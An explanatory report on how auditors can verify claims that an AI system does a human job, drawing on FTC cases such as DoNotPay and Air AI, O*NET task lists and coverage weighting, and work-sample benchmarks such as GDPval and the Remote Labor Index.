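# Verifying that an AI system performs a job in deployment

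## What it means to say that an AI system does a job

Companies that build or buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems often describe them by human roles, such as AI lawyer, AI order taker or AI call-centre agent. Verifying such a description means checking, with evidence that an outsider can inspect, whether the system does the work that people in that role do. Buyers want to know this before they sign a contract, and regulators want to know whether an advertisement is true. The evidence comes from benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems, and from records and experiments in real workplaces.

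### Three claims that sound like one

The sentence "our AI does the job of a customer service representative" can mean three things. It can mean that the system is able to do the tasks that make up the job, or that an employer or its customers use it for those tasks. The strongest claim is that the system has replaced the people who used to do the job and that the work gets done as well as before.

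None of these proves the others. A system may pass every laboratory test and have no users, perhaps because nobody has connected it to the employer's telephone lines and customer records. People also send work to tools that do it badly, so a log of a million conversations is good evidence of demand but poor evidence of quality.

Headcount is weak evidence of whether an AI system has taken over people's work. If an employer buys a voice agent and dismisses its representatives, their work may have gone to a contractor, to the remaining staff, or to customers who now wait longer and sometimes give up. An employer may also keep everyone on the payroll and move them to other duties while the system does all of their old work.

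An AI system does a job if it now performs all of the work in real operation, without anyone quietly doing part of it, and the results are at least as good as they were before. Such a system has taken over the job, whatever happened to the people who used to do it. Saying that a system can do the job is a claim only about its ability.

### Tasks, job functions and occupations

A task is one piece of work with a recognisable result, such as answering a billing question. A job function is the set of tasks and responsibilities that an employer assigns to one role. An occupation is a category in an official classification that groups similar jobs across employers.

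Labour statisticians draw much the same lines. The International Labour Organization's *Resolution Concerning Updating the International Standard Classification of Occupations* (2007) defines a job as the "tasks and duties performed, or meant to be performed, by one person", and an occupation as a set of jobs whose main tasks and duties are highly similar. This wording matters when testing an AI system. "Meant to be performed" includes duties that come up rarely or that staff neglect, while "main" lets an occupation leave out duties peculiar to one employer. "One person" is a poor unit for software, because a single system may do the work of two hundred representatives at once, or a fifth of the work of each, so it is safer to test the job function.

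A job can differ widely from the typical work of its occupation. The US classification groups jobs by the work performed, regardless of title, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2010 SOC User Guide* gives the example of a turnpike toll collector, who is classified under "Cashiers". Proof that a system does what cashiers typically do would leave much unproven about whether it can do a toll collector's job.

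So what belongs to a particular job function? US disability law has had to answer a version of this question, because an employer may expect an applicant to perform a job's essential duties but not its marginal ones. The federal rule, which appears in Corada's *Regulations to Implement the Equal Employment Provisions of the ADA* (the ADA is the Americans with Disabilities Act), uses "function" in a narrower sense than the one above, for a single duty. Its list of evidence is still a good starting point for an auditor:

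- the employer's own judgement, and job descriptions written before hiring began
- the time that staff spend on the duty
- the consequences of leaving the duty undone
- the terms of any collective agreement
- the experience of people who hold or have held the job

The employer's word is only one item on the list, which is appropriate when the employer also claims to have automated the role and gains from a short description of it. The time a task takes and the consequences of neglecting it can also conflict as evidence. A gas company's representatives might spend a few minutes a week on reports of leaks, but one mishandled report could do more harm than a year of wrong bills. The official guidance on the rule, which Corada also reproduces, gives no fixed ranking. The decision depends on the facts of each case, and evidence on the list carries no more weight than other evidence.

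Deployment is the use of a system for real work, where mistakes affect customers, patients or colleagues. An audit is a structured check of a claim against evidence, by someone who has access to the evidence and does not profit from the result.

### What a testable claim has to fix

Suppose a utility announces that its voice agent does the job of its customer service representatives. This invented claim is the report's running example, and a full audit of it comes near the end.

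As announced, nobody could test it. The utility would first have to settle five matters.

**The role.** The utility may employ different representatives for household accounts, business accounts and emergencies, and the three groups may share a title. If the agent answers only household calls, the claim should cover only the household representatives.

Representatives at different employers use different software, follow different rules and serve different customers. A good result at one utility is therefore a reason to expect a good result at another, but does not establish it.

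A claim that an AI system does a job "as well as a representative" needs a standard of comparison, which could be a new recruit, the average of the current team, or its best member. It also needs a measure, because the same agent can rank quite differently on calls per hour, correct bills and customer complaints.

A claim that an AI system does a job should state a maximum intervention rate, meaning the share of cases in which any person, wherever employed, has to step in. Suppose the agent receives 1,000 calls. It finishes 700 alone and passes 200 to a representative, and a remote worker corrects it in the other 100 without the caller knowing. The utility could report that the agent "handled" 80 per cent of calls, but the intervention rate is 30 per cent.

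Whether an AI system does a job can depend on the period considered. If a system that answers a utility's phones is tested over two calm weeks in spring, the test will not cover storms, when the phones matter most. Vendors also change their systems, so a result from March may describe software that was no longer in use by September.

A testable version might be that, over one calendar year, the agent performs the whole job function of this utility's household representatives, people step in on no more than 5 per cent of contacts, and the rates of wrong answers and repeat calls are no more than two percentage points higher than the representatives' rates the year before. The figures are invented, and one could fairly argue for stricter ones, but it matters more that the utility chooses them before anyone looks at the data.

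### Seven premises and two routes

An auditor can approach such a claim from tests or from the workplace. The route from tests needs four premises:

1. **The listed tasks cover the job.** Any test starts from a list of what the job involves. If the list leaves out a third of the work, a perfect score leaves out a third too.
2. **The system does those tasks to a professional standard.** Competent judges, comparing its work with that of people in the field, find it good enough.
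3. **It does them together and repeatedly, among other people.** A representative moves between tasks all day, remembers what a caller said earlier, asks a colleague when a record looks wrong, and gets the routine cases right every time.
4. **Test performance transfers.** What the system achieved on prepared cases holds up with the employer's own data, customers and software.

The route from the workplace needs three more:

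5. **People really use the system for the job's work.** Licences bought and accounts opened are not enough, and neither are conversations about something else.
6. **No hidden people do that work.** Staff at a contractor may be completing cases that the company credits to the software, a question at the centre of the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2025 action against the restaurant-technology company Presto Automation.
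7. **Results are at least as good as those of the people who did the work.** This takes a comparison with those people, on similar cases.

Premises 1 to 4 together support "can do the job", while premises 1 and 5 to 7 support "does the job". Both claims need premise 1 because workplace evidence can be as incomplete as a test. The utility's records might show excellent results on every call the agent took but omit other work the representatives did, such as chasing meter readings and writing to customers in arrears. Without a sound account of the job function, nobody can tell whether the records cover the whole job or only the easiest part.

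Workplace results can make premises 2 to 4 unnecessary, because once they show that a system does the job, no test is needed to show that it can. Tests are still useful because they are the only evidence available before deployment, and because they can cover emergencies so rare that a year of records contains only a handful.

Each route depends on several premises that must all hold, so an auditor can be fairly confident of each one but much less confident that they all hold. An auditor who is 90 per cent confident of each of the four premises on the route from tests can be at most 90 per cent confident that all four hold. That confidence is about 66 per cent (0.9⁴) if the premises are independent, and 60 per cent (1 − 4 × 0.1) if the doubts do not overlap.

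An unsupported premise does not make the claim false, since a system that nobody has tested may be excellent. The auditor's verdict on such a system is "not shown" rather than "shown to be untrue". This distinction mattered legally when a US federal agency challenged a company that advertised a robot lawyer.

### The "robot lawyer"

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to online help with consumer and legal problems, at one time for $36 every two months. It advertised the service as "the world's first robot lawyer", and its chief executive spoke of replacing "the $200-billion-dollar legal industry" with AI. Its website carried a quotation, attributed to the *Los Angeles Times*, about how closely the robot's work resembled that of human lawyers. It came from a high-school student's opinion piece in a section of the newspaper's site for young contributors.

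In September 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive advertising, announced charges against DoNotPay. The FTC's *Complaint* breaks "operates like a human lawyer" into narrower abilities, which is the first thing an auditor has to do. According to the complaint, DoNotPay claimed that its service applied the relevant law to a subscriber's own situation, drew on legal expertise to avoid complications such as filing deadlines, limits on compensation and questions of jurisdiction, and detected legal violations on business websites and advised on how to fix them. This is far from a full list of what lawyers do, but the FTC only needed to cover what the advertisements promised.

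The FTC's central allegation was that DoNotPay had never tested whether its law-related features operated like a human lawyer. According to the FTC, employees had not checked the quality and accuracy of the documents and advice that most of those features produced, and the company had not employed or retained attorneys to do so. The FTC also alleged that none of the underlying technology, which included a connection to OpenAI's ChatGPT, had been trained on a comprehensive and current body of US law or on applying law to facts. On these allegations, premise 2 of the seven, the professional standard, has no support, and premise 4 has nothing to transfer.

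Other allegations concern the work around the document. A lawyer asks a client questions, but according to the FTC, a subscriber who wanted to sue over an assault only had to enter a short phrase describing the incident. At the end of the chat, the service invited further questions or concerns, then answered anything the subscriber typed with the same irrelevant message about profile settings. It produced a half-page demand letter that described the event in a phrase. Drafting may be the most visible task in such a case, but a lawyer first has to find out what happened, and premise 3 covers this kind of work.

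The company's premise 5 was well supported, since subscribers did use the service for legal matters. But their use doesn't show that the help was good. Some complained that the service had not asked for information relevant to their claims, had missed important legal issues, or had produced unusable documents. Such complaints are a warning sign but a poor measure of quality, because they don't show how many users were satisfied or what a human lawyer would have achieved for the same people.

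The FTC's charges distinguished unproven claims from untrue ones. The first count alleged that the comparison with a human lawyer was false, misleading *or* unsubstantiated when DoNotPay made it. A separate count alleged that two claims anyone could check were false. DoNotPay had claimed that the service could examine a business website for hundreds of legal violations from an email address alone, and that a general membership included certain features, which were at times unavailable.

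DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, except for the facts needed to establish jurisdiction, so no judge weighed the evidence. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 14 January 2025 required it to pay $193,000 and to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The case is good evidence of the support a regulator expects for a claim that an AI system does a job, but weak evidence of what AI systems can do in law, especially systems newer than DoNotPay's.

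### "Competent and reliable evidence"

The order allows DoNotPay to say that its service performs like a lawyer, or like any other professional, only if the statement is not misleading and the company already has "competent and reliable evidence" that it is true. The order defines this as tests, studies or other evidence based on "the expertise of professionals" in the field. Qualified people must have carried out and evaluated the work objectively, and the profession must generally accept that it yields accurate and reliable results. The evidence must also be sufficient in quality and quantity by the standards of the field, when considered alongside everything else that is known.

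Much of this applies directly to an audit. The company must have the evidence when it makes the claim, and it must consider all the relevant evidence, not only the favourable results. For five years after it last makes the claim, it must also keep any test or complaint in its possession that calls the claim into question. An auditor needs such records to find out whether a vendor ran ten tests and published only the best one.

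The order gives less guidance on what to test. The Center for AI and Digital Policy had urged the FTC to require audits before deployment and throughout the system's life, but the FTC (2025) replied that the duty to hold evidence was enough without "specifically mandating testing and auditing". The company therefore decides how to produce its own evidence, and the agency judges it afterwards, if at all. The definition also relies on methods that a profession already accepts. Lawyers have long-standing ways of deciding who may practise, but those were designed for people and may not settle whether software does a lawyer's job. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), a note on a different FTC case with the same evidence requirement, the law firm Crowell & Moring described the standards for AI performance claims as still developing and expected them to involve information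 about a model's testing and training.

One objection to requiring proof that an AI system does a job is that it protects expensive professionals from cheap competition. Two FTC commissioners anticipated this. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, which the FTC's chair Lina Khan joined, Holyoak (2024) wrote that the settlement did not suggest consumers should use costly professional services, and argued that people benefit from AI only if they can trust what companies claim for it. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) went further. He doubted that aggressive enforcement of lawyers' monopoly would serve the public if a company did build a system that gave accurate legal advice and drafted effective documents. He also insisted that the FTC was holding AI companies to the same rule of honesty as every other business, and was not regulating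 AI as such. Both commissioners focused on whether companies can prove their claims, and neither implied that such a claim could never be true.

### From lawyers to telephone agents

The DoNotPay order binds only one company, and its rule on professional services covers work that calls for advanced learning or creative talent. The work of a utility's customer service representatives would probably fall outside that definition. The general ban on deceptive practices still covers claims about them, because it applies to any trade.

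The closest real example to the invented utility is Air AI, an Arizona company that sold small businesses a voice agent, coaching, and licences to resell the software. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025) quotes the company's claim that the agent could do "the entire job of a full time agent" without training or management. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, thought the case might be the first consumer protection action to allege deception about replacing human employees.

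The agent allegedly failed at basic tasks. It often could not place outbound calls, schedule appointments, take down email addresses or answer questions accurately, and buyers had to script an answer to every question a caller might ask. One buyer spent months building a test agent to answer questions about a few housing floor plans and book follow-up meetings. It read aloud parts of the script that were meant to stay silent, hung up moments after people answered, and made up replies where he had supplied none. He had in effect run a small work-sample test, which gives a system pieces of realistic work, and he decided that he could not show the product to his client. The scripting is a form of human help that is easy to overlook, because it happens before the first call and would not appear in a count of calls passed to a person.

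Air AI and its owners agreed to a settlement in March 2026. The FTC announced proposed terms that included an $18 million judgment, almost all of it suspended because the defendants could not pay, and $50,000 for consumer relief. Most of the case concerned promises about earnings and refunds, so it adds little to the DoNotPay order on how a company might prove that a voice agent does a representative's job.

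But in December 2025 the FTC set aside its 2024 order against another AI company, Rytr, after concluding that the original complaint had not met the requirements of the law and that the order burdened AI innovation. Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order* (2025) reports that the FTC said it would continue to pursue companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do. Companies in the United States therefore still need evidence for such claims, though they can largely choose what evidence to use.

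## Lists of occupational tasks and how much of a job they cover

A company that chooses its own evidence usually also chooses which tasks to test, and a short list makes it easy to get a good result. Checking Premise 1, that the listed tasks cover the job, guards against this. Researchers who study AI and work usually avoid the problem by starting from a public list that a government compiled for other purposes.

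### How O*NET describes a job

The most widely used list is the Occupational Information Network (O*NET), a free database from the US Department of Labor that describes 923 occupations. The database centres on task statements, each a sentence about something that people in the occupation do. The O*NET OnLine entry for customer service representatives has 13. One is to "refer unresolved customer grievances to designated departments for further investigation", and another is to check that a customer's problem was fixed.

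The entry also lists work activities, which are broader and are worded the same way for every occupation. For representatives, it lists 22 general activities, such as "Getting Information", and 14 more detailed ones, such as calculating the cost of goods or services. Activities can be used to compare a call centre with a law office, but they are too vague to test. For example, a system that is good at getting information may still be unable to find out why a household's bill has doubled.

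Each task also has three ratings, which O*NET OnLine's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores* defines:

- Relevance is the percentage of surveyed workers who say that the task is part of their job.
- Importance runs from 1 (not important) to 5 (extremely important).
- Frequency has seven steps, from once a year or less to hourly or more.

O*NET labels a task "core" if its relevance is at least 67 per cent and its average importance is at least 3. It labels all other tasks "supplemental".

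Most of the ratings come from people who do the work. O*NET randomly samples workplaces from a commercial register of about 18 million, then randomly samples workers within them. Each worker rates the task list for their own occupation and completes one of three longer questionnaires. For occupations that are hard to sample, O*NET surveys experts instead, including supervisors, trainers and experienced workers. Experts have supplied the data for about a quarter of occupations. O*NET expected that share to reach as much as 40 per cent by February 2027, because fewer employers and workers were answering the survey.

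O*NET updates its task ratings slowly. O*NET's *What's New?* (2026) lists new ratings for 205 occupations in the August 2026 release, but that was unusually many. O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* gives 90, 80 and 78 for the three previous yearly rounds, and at 80 a year, updating all 923 occupations would take more than eleven years. O*NET (2026) also counts all 923 as updated in 2025, but any change qualifies, including a new job title from an advertisement. An auditor should instead check O*NET's *Task Ratings* file, which gives the date, source and margin of error for each rating.

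Most other countries use the International Labour Organization's International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO). Its current version has 436 detailed groups but no worker ratings like O*NET's. The European Commission's counterpart is European Skills, Competences, Qualifications and Occupations (ESCO). It lists essential skills and competences for each occupation, places every occupation in an ISCO group and is available in 28 languages (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026, *The Delegation Divide*). Skills are a weaker starting point for an audit than tasks because a skill has no recognisable result to judge.

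### Working out coverage

Coverage is the share of a job's work that a test includes or an AI system does. Suppose the utility's household representatives have 20 tasks and its voice agent does 16 of them properly, so coverage by count is 80 per cent. If the other four, which include disputed bills and payment plans, take 45 per cent of a representative's week, coverage by time is 55 per cent, or 22 hours of a 40-hour week.

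The general formula is:

coverage = total weight of the tasks the system does ÷ total weight of all tasks in the job

A simple count weights every task equally, so the percentage of a job that an agent covers depends on how the list divides the work. O*NET's first task for customer service representatives combines giving information, taking orders, cancelling accounts and recording complaints. Listing these as four separate tasks could change the agent's percentage even if its performance stayed the same.

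Researchers often use importance multiplied by frequency as the weight, since O*NET supplies both. But frequency means how often people do a task, not how long it takes. Here are two of the utility's tasks, with invented figures:

| | Changing an address | Investigating a disputed bill |
|---|---|---|
| Importance (1–5) | 3 | 4 |
| Frequency (1–7) | 7 (hourly or more) | 5 (daily) |
| Importance × frequency | 21 | 20 |
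| Minutes per day | 24 (8 × 3 minutes) | 90 (1 × 90 minutes) |

If these two tasks were the whole job, an agent that only changed addresses would cover 51 per cent of it by importance and frequency (21 of 41), but 21 per cent by time (24 of 114 minutes). The frequency scale also compresses large differences. A task done every working hour is done about 2,000 times as often as one done once a year, but its frequency score is only seven times as high.

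If tasks are weighted by time, an agent could mishandle every gas-leak report and lose almost no coverage, because the reports take so little time. Multiplying importance by frequency hardly helps, because a leak report rated 5 for importance and 2 for frequency would weigh 10, less than half as much as an address change. An auditor can report coverage by time and keep a separate list of tasks that the system must do properly regardless of their weight.

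### Exposure is not performance

Calculating how much of a job an AI system covers requires judging, for each task, whether the system does it. Many published figures are instead based on exposure, a rating of whether AI could help with a task. One of the best-known measures, from Eloundou and colleagues (2024), counts a task as exposed if a large language model, alone or with added software, would cut the time it takes by at least half without loss of quality. Human annotators and GPT-4 judged this from task descriptions, without requiring an AI system to do the tasks.

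Exposure can be high in a job that still needs a person for every case. A radiologist may write reports much faster with a model's help, but must still read the images and sign. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño therefore built an index in October 2026 around a different question, which is whether a worker could hand the task over to an AI agent, meaning a system that can use software and carry out several steps by itself. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, rated all 18,796 task statements in O*NET on a four-level scale:

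- Level 0: the agent has no meaningful role.
- Level 1: a person does the task with step-by-step help.
- Level 2: the agent does substantial parts alone, but a person must do at least one essential step or check the work.
- Level 3: the agent does the whole task to the standard of a competent worker, and a person only assigns it and accepts the result.

The models also flagged four barriers for each task, separately from its level: a need for physical presence, legal or professional accountability, a need for personal trust, and a lack of access to systems or places. Separate flags are useful in an audit because a task can be technically easy for an agent while the law still requires a human signature, and a single score would hide why people remain involved.

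The models put 47.6 per cent of the task statements at level 2 and 2.4 per cent at level 3. After weighting by importance and frequency, and by employment in 146 countries, 35.2 per cent of the world's work was rated at least partly delegable and 2.5 per cent fully delegable. The paper describes these figures as shares of task time, but importance and frequency do not measure time. A variant that uses the models' guesses about how much of each task's time an agent could take over gives 29.5 per cent.

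For call centres, measured coverage depends heavily on whether tasks must be done "partly" or "fully" to count. Among contact centre salespersons, every task reached level 2 or above, but only 43 per cent of the work by weight reached level 3. A vendor could truthfully claim 100 per cent coverage, and the employer would still need people to finish or check more than half of the work. Accountability is a smaller obstacle in such jobs than in the professions. The models flagged it on about 11 per cent of clerical work and 45 per cent of professional work.

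The ratings depend on which model gives them and on the instructions it receives. Sonnet's ratings alone gave a world figure of 35.3 per cent, and Haiku's gave 51.4 per cent. The published index follows Sonnet closely because it takes the lower rating whenever the two disagree. When the researchers left in a default prompt telling Sonnet that it was a coding agent with tools, the share of the same 1,500-task sample that it put at level 2 or above rose from 37.6 to 56.8 per cent.

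A group of human raters, led by one of the two authors, also scored 300 tasks without seeing the models' answers. Their agreement with the models was high, with a weighted kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But of the 50 tasks that the human raters put at level 3, the models put 42 at level 2. The disagreement was mostly about whether a person still has to check the agent's work. A buyer needs to know this, and only a test of an actual agent can settle it.

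The index also ranks occupations in much the same order as exposure does. Its correlation with the measure by Eloundou and colleagues is 0.93, and Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño had stated in advance that anything above 0.80 would mean the index added little to exposure. They conclude that its value lies in the levels, the barriers and the worldwide reach. An auditor can easily use the ratings to decide which tasks to test hardest, but they are not evidence that any system has done those tasks.

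### Which jobs the benchmarks reach

Benchmarks provide evidence of performance, but they are concentrated in a few kinds of work. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (March 2026), Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues matched 43 benchmarks for AI agents to O*NET. The benchmarks contained 72,342 test tasks, and the researchers sampled tasks from the larger benchmarks. A language model assigned each sampled task to work domains, such as legal work, and to skills taken from O*NET's work activities. Two people checked 90 of these assignments, and agreement was about 90 per cent.

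The great majority of test tasks were in computing and mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6 per cent of US employment. Management received 1.4 per cent of the examples and legal work 0.3 per cent. Most tasks in both fields are digital (88 and 70 per cent), so physical work does not explain the gap. Wang and colleagues attribute it largely to benchmark makers' preference for tasks that are easy to describe and whose results are easy to check. They grant that better programming can speed up other kinds of work, but general programming tests miss much of what is specific to that work.

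The examples were also spread unevenly across skills, with many involving getting information or working with computers and few involving interacting with others. This is a serious gap for a claim about customer service, which is mostly conversation.

Wang and colleagues also report that the benchmarks together cover 56.5 per cent of work domains and 85.4 per cent of skills. These figures are not comparable with the utility's 55 per cent. A category counts as covered if it has one matching example, so a field with a handful of test tasks counts as much as one with thousands. Even the broadest single benchmarks, including GDPval, a work-sample test that also draws on O*NET, covered less than half of the domains.

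The mapping describes the benchmarks available in early 2026, and newer ones may have filled some gaps. An auditor can still usefully ask any vendor that cites a benchmark score how many of the audited job's tasks the benchmark contains.

### What the lists leave out

Because its task lists are incomplete, O*NET invites surveyed workers to write in missing tasks. The August 2026 release included such "emerging tasks" for 49 occupations. O*NET also removes tasks deliberately. Since release 29.0, it has kept a task only if at least 25 per cent of surveyed workers call it relevant, up from 10 per cent. In customer service, which has 2.8 million workers, the list can therefore omit a task that one worker in five does, even though more than half a million people do it.

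Some of the work appears in the database but not as a task. In the entry for customer service representatives, 42 per cent of respondents say they deal with unpleasant, angry or discourteous people every day. This is listed under working conditions, and none of the 13 tasks is to calm a caller down. An auditor who built a test from the task list alone could easily test the agent only on polite customers.

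One code also covers very different jobs. The 13 tasks include reviewing insurance policies, comparing returned merchandise with invoices, and working out whether extreme weather explains a high utility bill. Few representatives do all three. The utility's household team would never do the first two, and the list omits the leak reports it handles. An agent scored against the list could therefore lose marks for tasks outside the job and get no credit for handling a leak report, which could save a life.

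Slow updates matter more once AI enters a workplace, because AI changes the job. If an agent takes the routine calls, the calls that reach people become harder and longer, and staff acquire new tasks such as correcting the agent's records. Ratings from five years earlier then describe a mix of work that no longer exists. The occupational classification that O*NET uses dates from 2018, and the Office of Management and Budget's *Statistical Policy Directive No. 10 Standard Occupational Classification (SOC)* (2024) opened a review that could lead to a revision in 2028. O*NET plans to add remote work, electronic monitoring of staff and other features of modern jobs to its questions on working conditions. In *Modernizing Federal Workforce Information Tools* (2026), the Department of Labor asked the public how to make the database more timely and more detailed.

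The best reply to these objections is that a shared list makes claims comparable. O*NET's managers say that private job analyses can't sensibly be combined because each one describes work in its own terms. AI claims would have the same problem if every vendor wrote its own list. One company's 90 per cent and another's 70 per cent might describe the same ability, and vendors would be tempted to write lists that suited their products. Researchers also rely on O*NET's tasks to sort records of real AI use.

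That reply is persuasive for comparisons between systems or over time. It doesn't support premise 1 for a particular employer, because a list can be comparable and still leave out the leak reports. An auditor needs to start from the public list, base the verdict on a local one, and record every difference between them.

### Job analysis at the employer

A job analysis is a systematic study of what people in one role do. The O*NET method can be scaled down for this, and O*NET publishes customisable versions of its questionnaires. According to O*NET, the research organisation RAND used them to survey 5,100 members of the US armed forces about their military occupations, to match them with civilian ones, and concluded that the questionnaires were helpful.

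At the utility, the auditor could begin with the 13 official tasks, remove the ones about insurance and merchandise, and ask representatives and their supervisors what is missing. The auditor should ask separately which tasks people have done recently and which they are responsible for, because someone who has not taken a leak report this year may still have to take the next one. The auditor also needs to speak to people on different shifts, as night staff may handle most emergencies.

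Interviews show only what people remember and consider worth mentioning, so the auditor should also sit beside representatives and note what they do and for how long. Observation picks up small tasks that nobody lists, such as asking a colleague about an odd meter reading, but people may work differently when watched, and a week of observation can miss a storm. Call logs, customer records and emails cover the whole year, including storms, but omit whatever staff do outside these systems.

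Self-interest can also bias each source. The employer gains from a short list, while representatives who fear for their jobs gain from a long one. Where their accounts differ, the records will often show which is closer to the truth. The analysis should describe the job as it was before the agent was deployed, and the auditor should settle the list and the weights before seeing any of the agent's results.

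Some working time will not match any listed task, and the auditor must decide how to count it. Suppose representatives work 40 hours a week, not counting breaks, and the analysis can assign only 32 of those hours to listed tasks. If the agent does tasks that used to take 24 hours, it covers 75 per cent of the listed work but only 60 per cent of the job, because the list accounts for only 80 per cent of the hours (0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60). The other eight hours may be work the agent can do, but until someone finds out what they contain, they belong in the total and not in the agent's share.

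## Tests on samples of professional work

With a sound task list, an auditor knows what to test. Premise 2 is that the system does those tasks to a professional standard, and the usual evidence for it is a work-sample test. Four of the larger ones appeared between September 2025 and May 2026:

- Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, present OpenAI's test of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Anyone can download 220 of them.
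- Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, use 240 freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, developed the test with the data company Scale AI.
- Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Agents*, set 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The test comes from Mercor, a company that runs a marketplace for expert workers.
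- Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *JobBench*, cover 35 occupations with 130 tasks, all of them work that people say they would like to hand over to AI.

A vendor can quote a model's score on any of these tests without testing its own product, so an auditor needs to know how the test's makers arrived at the score.

### Where the tasks come from

GDPval covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US economic output. In each sector, it includes the occupations with the largest total pay, provided that at least 60 per cent of the work is digital by O*NET's task ratings. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task has a request, any reference files and a finished product, and went through at least three human reviews. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

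GDPval covers 44 occupations, including customer service representatives, so the vendor of the utility's voice agent could cite it. But its 220 public tasks match only 208 of the 1,470 O*NET tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues counted, or 14 per cent, and a good score is no evidence about the other tasks.

The Remote Labor Index consists mostly of work that clients had already paid for. Its makers recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork and bought samples of their past projects for $41 each on average. Each project includes a brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work, such as a product animation, a floor plan or a piece of music. Half of the projects took more than 11.5 hours, and the average price was $633. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) consider these tasks more realistic than ones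 that experts devised for a test.

The Remote Labor Index also excludes physical jobs, work whose results take time to appear (such as improving a website's search ranking), and work that requires dealing with people along the way (such as live telephone conversations). It covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of freelance work.

For APEX-Agents, teams of professionals acted out 33 client projects for five to ten days each, in roles such as partner and analyst, with one expert playing the customer. They sent the emails and built the spreadsheets that such projects need, then wrote tasks that someone could complete from the resulting files. Vidgen and colleagues also asked 227 professionals how they spend their time. Core activities, on which the tasks are modelled, took up 47 per cent of their time. The rest went on meetings, communications, administration, learning and unproductive time, so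 even a perfect score would leave about half of the working week untested.

JobBench builds on a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated how much they would like an AI agent to take over each O*NET task in their occupation. Li and colleagues included only work that scored above 3 on a five-point scale, so the test leaves out work that people would rather do themselves. The researchers describe their aim as helping workers, not replacing them. A vendor that cites JobBench to show that its system does a whole job is using it for a purpose they rejected.

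The way tasks are selected also affects how hard they are, so neither test is a random sample of the work people do. Experts writing for APEX-Agents could see how leading models answered a draft task and then make it harder, so the test probably contains a larger share of tasks that models fail than ordinary work does. JobBench ran several agents on each draft task and kept it only if the agents together satisfied more than 90 per cent of the marking scheme. This removes tasks with faulty marking schemes, but it also removes any sound task that no agent could do.

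### What the system receives

In all four tests the system gets one written request and usually some files, works alone, and hands in one result. It can't ask the client what a phrase means or revise a draft after feedback.

The tests differ in how much the system has to sort out for itself. Brand and Burnham point out that GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply only the information the task needs, while information in an office is much messier. This distorts the Remote Labor Index less, because freelancers often start from a self-contained brief. A project in APEX-Agents has 166 files on average, including duplicates and unrelated work, and nine applications such as mail, calendar and spreadsheets. A JobBench task has about four files, which may contradict one another.

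Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much it matters that GDPval's requests are well specified. They cut the requests to 42 per cent of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data, how to approach the problem and what format to use. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives the example of a lawyer who may have to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right document. Callers to a utility rarely make well-specified requests either. Someone who rings about a high bill may have a faulty meter, a new electric heater or a neighbour's account number.

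The choice of tools can affect a score as much as the choice of model. Brand and Burnham suspected in February 2026 that poor tools were making models look less capable than they were. In the first runs of the Remote Labor Index, agents had one hour per project and little professional software preinstalled. Some agents used a Linux desktop, which does not run popular design programs such as Photoshop, so they had to use weaker substitutes. In APEX-Agents, the model had to manage 79 tools itself, many of which only repackaged standard programming tools that models already know how to use.

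Later results suggest that a model's score depends partly on the software and prompt used with it. On JobBench, GPT-5.4 scored 38.9 with OpenAI's Codex CLI, 34.6 with OpenCode and 33.1 with OpenClaw. On GDPval, a longer prompt that told GPT-5 to check its layouts and calculations, with some extra help from software, raised the rate at which graders preferred its work by about five percentage points. Different settings can also make scores on the same tasks incomparable. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) includes a run of APEX-Agents with the models' default reasoning effort and an older set of applications, and warns against comparing its scores with the public leaderboard, which uses maximum effort and the latest applications.

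A benchmark score therefore measures a model with particular tools and settings. A low score is weak evidence that the model could not do the work with better tools. An excellent score is equally weak evidence about a voice agent that a vendor builds on the model, because the agent has different tools and a different job.

### Who judges, and against what

GDPval's graders are experienced professionals in the same occupation as the task. They see the request and the reference files, and they rank two or more unlabeled finished products, one of which was made by the professional who wrote the task. A comparison takes over an hour on average. In the published study, each model attempted each task three times, and three people graded each attempt.

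The comparison was not perfectly blind, because Claude models often wrote in the first person, OpenAI's models tended to use long dashes, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Two professionals who judged the same output agreed 71 per cent of the time, with a win from one and a tie from the other counted as half agreement. Any single verdict is therefore quite unreliable, and only the average over many tasks is useful.

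For the Remote Labor Index, trained evaluators and subject experts compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. They rate it 1 if it falls short, 2 if it satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's did, and 3 if it is better overall. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects rated 2 or 3, so it is a win-or-tie rate with a stricter definition of a tie.

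Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed more than 94 per cent of the time, but almost every output failed in that first round. Two evaluators who each rejected 97.5 per cent of outputs at random would agree 95 per cent of the time (0.975² + 0.025²). The reported agreement rate is therefore little evidence of how evaluators treat close cases, which have become more common as scores have risen.

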